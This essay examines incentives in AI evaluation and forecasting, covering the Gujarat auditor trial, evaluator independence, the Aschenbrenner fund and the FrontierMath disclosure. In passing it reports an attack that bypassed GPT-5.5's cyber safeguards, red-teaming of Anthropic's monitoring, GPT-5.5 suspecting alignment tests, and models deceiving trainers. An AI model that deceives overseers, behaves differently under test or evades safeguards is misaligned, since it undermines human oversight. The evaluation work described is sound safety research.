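Nobody has run an experiment on how payment affects AI evaluators, but a very good one exists for pollution auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required certain factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

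The researchers worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial with 473 factories, and assigned about half of them at random to a new system. It changed four things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

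Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest cut the most.

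Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one, in which the factory no longer hired and paid them. Because these were the same firms with the same reputations to protect, the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

### How far Gujarat carries over to AI

Under some new AI laws, as in the old Gujarat system, companies hire their own auditors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes an Illinois law that requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance. The audits start in 2028. The law creates steady demand for evaluators, so they will have less need to persuade labs that testing is worthwhile, but they will still be hired by the developers they audit.

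*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) draws a similar warning from the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. AI developers can likewise shop around for testers.

The trial is less applicable to AI in other respects. The engineers in Gujarat could measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the result with a legal limit, but most AI dangers have no agreed limit, and an honest evaluator might report either 6 hours or 13 for the same model. A second evaluator could still repeat a sample of the first one's tests if the developer kept the same version of the model available. Assigning evaluators at random would be harder because only a few organisations can do the most specialised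 work.

The incentives also differ, because a factory always wants a low reading, while an AI lab may be happy with a high one for hacking or autonomous work. The lab may be unhappy only with evidence that its model deceives people or that its safeguards fail. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that labs have used "somewhat scary capability results to their own advantage", which puts evaluators under suspicion of helping with the publicity. A payment system would therefore need to remove the pressure for impressive results as well as for reassuring ones.

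Finally, the trial made all its changes at once, so its results can't separate the effect of payment from that of the repeat measurements. This matters for METR, which takes no fees from labs but still needs their permission for access. The Gujarat results support separating evaluators from the companies they assess and checking the evaluators' work, but they don't show that ending payment would be enough. They also don't suggest that AI evaluators are falsifying results, and there is no public evidence that any of them has.

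### Whether evaluators are too close to the labs

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke its access at will. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts lab staff. SE Gyges points out that professional rules would require a financial auditor to withdraw over some relationships of this kind.

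The point about revocable access is the strongest. Anthropic has compared its arrangement with that of bank examiners, but a bank can't tell its examiners to leave. The social ties are harder to weigh, because most people who understand frontier models know one another, and an evaluator without such contacts might be independent but lack expertise. METR's disclosure is good practice, though readers still can't tell from it what difference a friendship made. Evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for their own field, covering access, pay that depends on results, and when to withdraw.

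The best defence of evaluators is their published findings. METR reports that a staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and found several new vulnerabilities. The AI Security Institute found a single attack that bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. Apollo reported that GPT-5.5 showed no sign of deliberately failing tests, but that result became much less reassuring for OpenAI because Apollo also reported that in 52% of the samples the model's reasoning suggested that it suspected a test of its alignment.

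Reports of failed monitoring and safeguards are more convincing evidence of an evaluator's independence than reports of high hacking scores, because the failures are hard to advertise. METR's correction to GPT-5.4's score is also convincing because it made the model look less capable and less honest. OpenAI cited all three evaluators' findings about its models in its guide, which suggests that it tolerates some bad news. But outsiders see only what evaluators published, and can't tell how many findings stayed private because of a contract or a worried manager.

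Reputation should also help keep evaluators honest. METR's influence depends almost entirely on people trusting it, and a single exposed whitewash could end that influence. But this deters whitewashing only if exposure is likely. In Gujarat, where nobody had been checking, reputation did very little. AI evaluators probably face more scrutiny, because several of them often test the same model and users discover some failures after release. Rare and catastrophic failures are an exception, and people need evaluators' judgment most for those.

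Another criticism applies even to fully independent evaluators. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that testing organisations let companies proceed until someone proves that a system is dangerous, when companies should have to prove that it is safe. It notes that the AI Security Institute says its own evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of safety. If evaluations are incomplete, a lab can benefit from an honest test that finds no danger, because the public may conclude that the system is safe. Evaluators could reduce this problem by stating prominently what they didn't test, though this would make their work seem less valuable.

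### Proposals for pooled funding

Labs and evaluators can fairly say that hardly anyone else will pay for testing. Donors are few, governments have been slow, and the public benefits from good tests without paying for them. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest that the labs pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million each when the top companies were spending $19 billion to $100 billion. Evaluators who worked with a single company would have to rotate after a set period.

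The sums have grown since. The same percentage of Anthropic's $895 billion in spending commitments would be about $450 million, spread over the life of the contracts. Anthropic already expects to spend at least $200 million a year on its arrangement with Accenture. Cost is therefore no longer a good objection to a pool, and a lab that preferred to pay testers directly would need to explain why it wanted to choose them.

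Koivula and Tlaie would start the fund through the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own industry body, with an independent nonprofit in charge. Kalkar and colleagues want a firmer separation, with compulsory fees and no role for companies or evaluators in running the fund. They compare several existing bodies:

| Body | Who provides the money | Lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| US accounting oversight board (PCAOB) | Public companies and brokers, by law | Compulsory fees can support an independent body |
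| US Food and Drug Administration | Drug companies pay fees towards its reviews | Companies can pay without choosing who decides |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million | The board still needs Meta to top up the trust |
| Health Effects Institute | The US government and vehicle makers jointly | Separate committees can keep funders away from reviews |

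Meta's Oversight Board illustrates a risk in any voluntary funding scheme. Meta can't take back the money it puts in the board's trust, but that money can run out, and a board that hopes for more has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Compulsory fees avoid this problem, but they require a law, and the labs will lobby over what it says.

Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations in the evaluation business, and they argue that paid verification should cover everyday uses of AI as well as catastrophic risks. They have an interest in this proposal because it would create a lot of work for organisations like theirs, but it is also a sensible response to a field that has concentrated on a few kinds of danger. They also propose paying evaluators for completing agreed stages of work, regardless of their findings, which would limit the most obvious abuse.

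A pool would remove much of an evaluator's reason to please a particular lab, but evaluators would still have a reason to exaggerate what testing can achieve, because they all gain if the fund buys more tests. Kalkar and colleagues also offer a partial remedy for this. Evaluators would have to disclose when no reliable method exists for a question, and they could report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company couldn't pass by withholding information. An evaluator would have much less reason to oversell its tests if it could earn the same fee for that finding as for a confident one.

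## Forecasters with money or reputation at stake

Forecasters make claims about models nobody has built yet, whereas evaluators charge for measuring existing ones. Some forecasters have far more than a fee at stake in their claims. Leopold Aschenbrenner is the extreme case, because he launched a forecast and an investment fund together.

### The forecast in *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for leaking information. He says he had only shared a safety document with outside researchers for comment. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay. In its first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he wrote that it was "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

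His method was to count orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases. Training compute had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms were adding the equivalent of another half. Over four years, those two trends multiply effective compute by

$$10^{4 \times (0.5 + 0.5)} = 10{,}000$$

Aschenbrenner's headline figure was about 100,000. The extra factor of ten depends on the trends speeding up, and he thought spending might grow fast enough to raise compute nearly a thousandfold by the end of 2027, rather than a hundredfold. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", his word for removing obvious handicaps, for example by giving a model tools or time to think.

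Aschenbrenner then had to translate compute into ability. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and argued that another jump of the same size would bring models to the level of an expert. This is the weakest step, because no scaling law relates a model's loss to years of schooling. He called the comparison "difficult and flawed" himself, but his forecast depends on it.

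His best argument was that people who distrusted the trends had made worse forecasts. In August 2021, the best models scored about 5% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and professional forecasters predicted how well AI would do on it by the following June. The actual score was 50%, far above the top of their range.

"Strikingly plausible" might mean a 20% or a 70% chance, so nobody could show the forecast was wrong even if 2027 ended without such a model.

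### The fund

The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* describes the fund, Situational Awareness LP, as launched alongside Aschenbrenner's essay. Aschenbrenner was open about the fund. His personal website named its backers, who included former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman and Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison, according to a report in The Information that Caruso quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Aschenbrenner also discussed the firm in a podcast interview tied to the launch. "If AGI were priced in tomorrow, you could maybe make 100x," he said, according to Goldman (2025) in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*.

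Large American investment managers must report their holdings of US-listed shares every quarter on a form called a 13F. The fund's filings show how quickly it grew and shrank.

| Date | Reported holdings |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | $0.25 billion |
| 31 December 2025 | $5.5 billion |
| 30 June 2026 | $20.2 billion |
| 30 September 2026 | $1.6 billion |

At the end of 2025, the largest reported positions of Aschenbrenner's fund were in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power; Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells; and the chipmaker Intel. He was betting more on the companies that supply power and hardware to AI developers than on the companies that train models.

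The fund nearly collapsed in July 2026. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Aschenbrenner had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital. With three dollars borrowed per dollar of capital, a 25% fall in the investments wipes out the capital, and some memory-chip shares fell by 30%. When banks demanded more collateral, he sold shares to raise it, which pushed prices down further. Citadel, a much larger hedge fund, then bought most of his public portfolio at more than 10% below market value.

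Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund had lost 67% in a month, which left it with $10 billion. That implies it held about $30 billion at the start of July. Roytburg gives a peak of $45 billion, while Barchart had reported a little over $20 billion in June, so the published figures may not all measure the same thing. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports that the fund was still up 88.5% for the year at the end of September.

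The 92% fall in reported holdings exaggerates how far Aschenbrenner retreated. Beren (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter*, points out that the reporting form excludes cash, private stakes and bets on falling prices. The fund's stake in Anthropic, which was still private in September, therefore did not appear. The form also counts options at the value of the underlying shares, not at the value of the options themselves.

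None of these returns is a test of the forecast. Chip and power shares rise when companies spend heavily on data centres, whether or not the spending leads to AGI. If banks had closed the fund in July 2026, its investors would have lost everything even if AGI then arrived on schedule.

### What a bet on one's own forecast shows

Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher and friend of Aschenbrenner, told Goldman that the fund was Aschenbrenner's way of saying "I am literally putting my money where my mouth is". A spokesperson said Aschenbrenner had invested almost all of his net worth in it. Several former colleagues at OpenAI saw it as hype repackaged into a pitch for a hedge fund.

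They can both be right, because a bet affects a forecaster's credibility differently over time. Investing his savings in a forecast shows that he believes it, since he will lose money if he is wrong. Once he owns the shares, he gains whenever other people come to agree with him, so what he says afterwards is less reliable. Goldman gives an example from January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap, capable model and AI shares fell. Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund bought shares, and a major technology fund reportedly held off selling after one of its analysts said, "Leopold says it's fine."

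The bet is also harder to interpret because most of the money belongs to other people. In a March 2026 filing, Aschenbrenner's firm reported that it and its related people owned about 4% of the fund. Suppose a manager owns 4% of a $1 billion fund and keeps 20% of his clients' profits, a common rate. If the fund gains 50%, he makes $20 million on his own stake and $96 million in fees. If it loses 50%, he loses only $20 million. Such a manager has an incentive to take bigger risks than his beliefs alone would justify, and a strong reason to persuade new clients.

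There is some evidence that Aschenbrenner held his beliefs before he had a fund. A former OpenAI employee remembered him previewing the essay's themes at a company meeting. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of his predictions, reports his claim that he gave up nearly $1 million in shares by refusing a departure agreement that would have barred him from criticising OpenAI. That shows he would pay to speak freely, though he may already have been planning the fund. He has gained other interests since. Anthropic became the fund's largest private investment, and in July 2026 he was about to marry Avital Balwit, the chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive.

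The essay's technical predictions have mostly been accurate. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* credits him with foreseeing models that answer better when they think for longer, which OpenAI released within months, and with predicting that electricity would limit the American build-out. He expected models to master GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, within a generation or two. The best model he cited scored 60%, and by May 2026 one had scored 94%. According to the review, anyone who read the industry's investor presentations could have made many of these predictions.

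His political predictions have done badly so far. He expected the US government to tighten export controls and to absorb the leading labs into something like the Manhattan Project by 2027 or 2028. It has loosened the controls and hasn't taken over any lab. According to the review, his optimism that AI would generalise benignly from its training has held up worst, because models deceived their trainers in later experiments. His main forecast still has a year to run.

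### Other ways to make a living from forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which modelled the effect of Anthropic's six-week training delay, is a nonprofit that depends on donors and readers. It made its name with *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. By August 2026 its forecasters had moved to later dates. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. They were admitting that the year in their most famous title was probably too early, which is awkward for a group that depends on its reputation.

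Three months later they changed their minds again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and called for an industry-wide pause. The new date vindicates the group's scenario and makes its cause more urgent, so it deserves some suspicion. But the change followed new evidence from METR, which had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues attributed a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI itself, and disclosed that even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

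The forecasters may have revised their forecast too much. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3, and at 1.3 the model's error would be much smaller. METR also heavily redacted its report, so outsiders can't check the number behind the new forecast.

Forecasters can move into the AI industry. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett announced Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces for training AI to do people's jobs. All three had worked at Epoch AI, a research group that publishes widely used data on AI trends and built the FrontierMath benchmark. Friedman and Patrick Collison, who had backed Aschenbrenner's fund, invested in Mechanize.

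In an interview that month with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil, a founder of Mechanize, put the arrival of AI that could fully replace a remote worker at around 2045. This forecast seems to go against his commercial interest, since investors generally prefer earlier returns. A slow transition would also benefit Mechanize, by giving it decades of customers and making its work seem less alarming to regulators, but if Erdil had chosen a date to raise money, he would probably have chosen an earlier one.

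Forecasting firms such as Good Judgment Inc. sell probabilities to companies and governments. Metaculus runs a public forecasting platform and tournaments that clients sponsor. Both can publish scores on questions whose answers are known, so clients can see how accurate the forecasts were. But when a question is about the distant future, the client pays years before anyone can check the forecast.

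Prediction markets earn money from trading, whichever side wins. Someone who buys a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, for 30 cents, is betting that its probability is above 30%. The exchange doesn't care who is right, but it isn't indifferent to uncertainty. Under its 2025 fee schedule, the American exchange Kalshi generally charged

$$\text{fee per contract} = 0.07 \times p(1-p)$$

where *p* is the price in dollars. That is 1.75 cents at a price of 50 cents, but only a third of a cent at 95 cents. An exchange therefore profits most from questions on which people disagree, and has a reason to list them.

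Traders have a financial reason to be accurate, but markets handle the most important AI questions poorly. If savings earn 5% a year, a guaranteed dollar in four years is worth 82 cents today, so prices on distant events tend to be too low unless the exchange pays interest. Markets also can't pay out a winning bet that AI will destroy humanity, because no one would be alive to collect.

### METR's time horizon

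Forecasters of every kind use METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports it at two levels of reliability, 50% and 80%. To estimate it, METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a logistic curve, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The curve amounts to

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

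where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* the model's 50% horizon, and *β* a measure of how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If *h* is 8 hours and *β* is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, half of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. So a model with an eight-hour horizon can't be trusted with a day's work, and the figure has nothing to do with how long the model itself runs.

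*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and noted that the trend might have sped up since 2024. The trend had sped up, and more recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months.

A trend in doubling times turns into a date by simple arithmetic. If the horizon is *h* now and doubles every *D* months, it reaches a target *H* after

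$$D \times \log_2(H/h) \text{ months}$$

If a model has a horizon of 16 hours in December 2026, reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes seven doublings.

| Doubling time | Wait | Target reached |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 21 months | September 2028 |
| 4 months | 28 months | April 2029 |
| 5 months | 35 months | November 2029 |
| 7 months | 49 months | January 2031 |

Whether the doubling time appears to be four months or seven can depend on a scoring decision. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. By March 2026, when GPT-5.4 came out, doubling every seven months would give a horizon of about 5 hours, and doubling every four months would give about 11.5 hours. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 was 13 hours before its reviewers' correction and 6 hours after it. A forecaster who relied on these two models could have got either doubling time, though two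 models are too few to establish a trend.

METR has been open about the uncertainty in its measurements. In February 2026 it estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. It called the measurement extremely noisy because the model could do nearly all of the tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". That message suits METR's interests as an evaluator, but it also undermines the chart that made METR famous.

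An outsider, ErnestScribbler (2026), also checked the chart in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redoing the analysis to allow for METR's imperfect knowledge of how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at four months per doubling that shifts a forecast by only about five months. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they are and the doubling time could also be wrong, but this possible bias remains untested.

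A larger problem is that success on METR's tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of the trend with figures OpenAI and Google had published on their internal AI use. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long as either company's figure.

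Even these gaps are smaller than they sound, because growth is exponential. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so horizons in real work would lag by about 20 months if they also doubled every four months. Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts between June and October 2026 is more damaging, because it would mean the lag is getting longer. Five months is a short period, but OpenAI had little to gain from publishing figures that made its models look slow.

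Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review report that models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Because the staff were judging attempts at their own job, an independent assessment would help, but the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

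Investors and journalists have often claimed more from the chart than METR did. In January 2026 Sequoia Capital, a venture firm that has invested in OpenAI, published the essay *2026: This is AGI*. It extended the seven-month doubling trend to predict agents that reliably complete a day's expert work by 2028, a year's by 2034 and a century's by 2037. A century of work is far longer than any task METR has timed a person doing. A Newsroom America article repeats a warning that people often misinterpret the chart, but it attributes a four-month doubling time to the original version, which reported seven months.

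### Why honest forecasts don't always pay

A forecaster who will receive a score can have a good reason to be honest. The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues used on language models, works for people as well. If a forecaster gives an event probability *p*, the penalty is (1 − *p*)² if it happens and *p*² if it doesn't. For someone who privately believes that the probability is *q*, the expected penalty is

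$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Take a forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2027:

| Published probability | Penalty if AGI arrives | Penalty if it doesn't | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Any answer other than 30% makes the expected penalty worse. Economists call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

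Public attention works more like a contest, in which the forecaster who came closest gets most of the credit. Suppose ten forecasters all agree that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in 2028, a 30% chance in 2032 and a 20% chance in 2040. If all ten name 2028, the year they think most likely, each has a one-in-twenty chance of winning, assuming ties are broken at random. A forecaster who switches to 2040 has a one-in-five chance. Forecasters will keep switching until five name 2028, three name 2032 and two name 2040, and the public will see them disagree even though they all hold the same beliefs. At that point each has a one-in-ten chance of winning, and nobody gains by switching.

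David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum proved a result of this kind in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999). They also found that, in published forecasts of American economic growth, forecasters strayed furthest from the consensus when they worked for the types of business that gained most from publicity, such as independent forecasting firms.

*The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006), by Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen, confirmed that winner-take-all contests lead forecasters to exaggerate their differences. It also found that forecasters who want to seem well informed, and whose audience takes their statements at face value, have a reason to shade their forecasts towards the consensus, because a forecast far from it is more likely to look foolish. The wish to impress an audience may therefore lead an AI researcher at a cautious institution to give a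 longer timeline than they believe, just as it leads a newsletter writer to give a shorter one.

AI forecasting has the extra difficulty that forecasters can be rewarded long before their predictions can be checked. Aschenbrenner raised money within months of publishing, and anyone who predicts AGI for 2045 will probably have retired by then. Numerical forecasts with near dates can at least be scored. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%, and readers will be able to check that forecast against the outcome in a little over a year.

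### How forecasts since 2022 have scored

The best early record comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran in 2022. Participants forecast when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top high-school students. Specialists gave an 8.6% chance of this happening by 2025, and superforecasters, who have unusually good records on other questions, gave 2.3%. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard. The specialists' Brier penalty was 0.84 and the superforecasters' was 0.95, while a forecast of 50% would have earned 0.25. A miss on one question could be bad luck, but the MATH forecasters had also underestimated AI progress a year earlier.

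Other forecasts have missed in both directions.

| Forecast | Outcome so far | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tournament, 2022: AI gold medal by 2025 very unlikely | Happened in July 2025 | Too slow |
| Elon Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than the smartest human "probably next year, within two years" | Models still trailed people on judgment in November 2026 | Too fast |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024: science benchmark mastered in a generation or two | 94% by May 2026 | About right |
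| Aschenbrenner, June 2024: government takes over the labs by 2027 or 2028 | No sign of it | Probably too fast |
| METR's seven-month trend, 2025 | Horizons doubled about every four months | Too slow |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025: length of task AI can do | Over 110 times the figures inside OpenAI and Google | Too fast |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026: under 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November | Happened, if METR's estimate is right | Too slow |

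Most of the forecasts that underestimated the speed of progress concerned benchmarks or the pace of research, where a computer can check the answers. Those that overestimated it mostly concerned governments, judgment or everyday work. This fits the gap between tests and practical use that Naam and METR both found, and suggests treating forecasts of test scores differently from forecasts of AI's effect on the economy.

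The forecasters' errors don't consistently match their commercial interests. Musk was wrong in the direction that suited him, since his company xAI announced a $6 billion funding round the month after his prediction. Aschenbrenner had as much to gain from short timelines but was right about most of the technology. The superforecasters had nothing to sell, but a reader who trusted only them would have been the least prepared for what happened in mathematics.

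## FrontierMath's undisclosed funder and the disclosure rules that exist now

Forecasters rely on benchmark scores. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of original problems that can occupy a professional mathematician for hours or days. Six weeks earlier, no model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI had built and launched the test without publicly disclosing that OpenAI funded it.

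### Who knew what, and when

Nat Friedman, an investor in Aschenbrenner's fund, paid for a pilot of FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch then approached several possible funders and reached a deal with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems. OpenAI owned the problems and received the solutions. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with others. Among AI companies, only OpenAI could therefore run the test on its own models whenever it liked.

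Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly. Epoch asked before the launch in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before announcing o3. The web page *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced the benchmark, which was built with more than 60 mathematicians. Epoch later added its thanks to OpenAI and a conflict of interest statement to that page.

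Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*, reports that an Epoch contractor drew public attention to the funding in a January blog post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The contractor noted that the first four versions of the benchmark's paper didn't mention OpenAI. The fifth, dated 20 December, thanked the company for its "support in creating the benchmark".

| | Public from November 2024 | Public from 20 December 2024 | Public from January 2025 |
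|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Nothing | OpenAI gave "support" | OpenAI commissioned 300 problems |
| Ownership | Nothing | Nothing | OpenAI owns them |
| OpenAI's access | Nothing | Nothing | All the problems, and all but 50 of the solutions |

Many of the mathematicians knew no more than the public. To prevent leaks, Epoch had asked them to sign confidentiality agreements and not to email their problems. Some might have refused to take part if they had known a frontier lab would receive their work.

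Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply to the post. He wrote that the contract "specifically prevented us" from revealing the funder or its access, and that Epoch should have insisted on openness with contributors. Epoch AI later took more of the blame. The contract had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, but it told only some of them, without naming OpenAI. So although OpenAI's terms explain why the public didn't know, they don't explain why so many of the mathematicians weren't told that an AI company was involved.

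Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they begin work, and to publish sponsorships from the start. It now discloses OpenAI's funding and access on the benchmark's page, and Our World in Data repeats the funding disclosure when it republishes the scores.

The secrecy suited OpenAI, because a record on an outside test is more impressive than one on a test the company commissioned. OpenAI let Epoch disclose the connection just in time for OpenAI's announcement, which suggests that someone at the company had considered the timing. But a company determined to hide the connection would have kept refusing permission, and companies often keep partnerships quiet until a product is ready. Epoch also had an interest, since OpenAI had commissioned a harder set of problems from it as well.

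### Why o3 scored 25% in December and 10% in April

On the December livestream, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said o3 had scored over 25% in internal tests with "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning OpenAI let it do a lot of computing on each problem. OpenAI released o3 to the public the following April. Epoch then ran its own test, in which the released model scored about 10%, and published the result on 18 April, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

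Epoch suggested that the difference might have arisen because OpenAI used better software around the model, more computing per problem, or a different selection of problems, since the December version of the test had 180 problems and Epoch's had 290.

The selection of problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems means 29 correct answers. If the 290 problems included all 180 from the smaller set, and all 29 correct answers were among those 180, o3 would still have scored only 16% on the smaller set. The rest of the gap must come from the model or its settings. Candid.Technology quotes Wenda Zhou of OpenAI as saying that the company had optimised the released version to be cheaper to run and more generally useful. ARC Prize, which runs a different reasoning test, calls the December model "o3-preview" to distinguish it from the released one. On that test, o3-preview scored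 76% with limited computing and 88% without the limit.

BusinessGhana notes that OpenAI had also published a lower score in December, which matched the one Epoch later found. Anyone who studied the December chart could therefore have expected roughly that result. OpenAI's headline figure was accurate for a model and a computing budget that its customers never received, so the announcement was misleading but not false.

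Outsiders can rarely check results even this much. For *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues collected about 100,000 published results and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. Where several organisations had reported scores on the same measure, the scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

### Whether OpenAI cheated

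Gary Marcus told Fortune that OpenAI's presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful", and demanded to know if the company had trained on the problems. No evidence has emerged that it did. OpenAI had verbally agreed with Epoch not to, and Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 "at all". Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought the score was genuine, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

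A lab that promises not to train on a test can still inflate its score by using the test to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a lab has 20 versions, each of which would solve 20% of such problems in the long run, and tries them all on 180 problems. Luck gives each score a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. If each version's luck were independent, the best score would average about 26%. Real versions tend to fail on the same problems, so the effect would be smaller. McAleese's denial covers both training on the test and using it to choose between versions, but outsiders have only his word for it.

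Epoch's safeguard was to withhold the solutions to 50 randomly chosen problems. A model that had learned the solutions to the other 250 should do worse on those 50. However, Epoch was still finishing this set in January 2025, after OpenAI had announced its score. A set of 50 problems can also reveal only a large difference. If a model scores around 25%, its scores on the two groups would have to differ by about 13 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

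The benchmark also contained errors, which had nothing to do with its funder. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. At the launch, Besiroglu and colleagues had reported errors in about 1 in 20 problems, based on second reviews of a sample. Scores from before and after the update aren't comparable. The errors could help to detect whether a model had memorised the solutions, because it would repeat their mistakes.

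Epoch and OpenAI clearly failed to disclose a conflict of interest. The case that the score was rigged is much weaker, because it consists only of an opportunity and a motive. The best independent test so far produced a lower result, but there is an ordinary explanation for that.

### What evaluators and authors must disclose

Epoch could post its paper without a funding statement because most preprint servers don't require one. There are more disclosure rules now, but they cover different people.

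| Rule | Who must disclose | What, and to whom | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators | Evaluators who adopt it | Conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, to readers of their reports | No legal penalty |
| Funding statements at journals and at conferences such as NeurIPS | Authors of accepted papers | Funding and competing interests, to readers of the paper | The publisher can correct or retract the paper |
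| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that sign it | Reports from independent outside evaluators, or a reason for having none, to the EU's AI Office | Possible fines under the AI Act, of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | How far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risk, to the public | Up to $1 million per violation |
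| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Largely the same as in California | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

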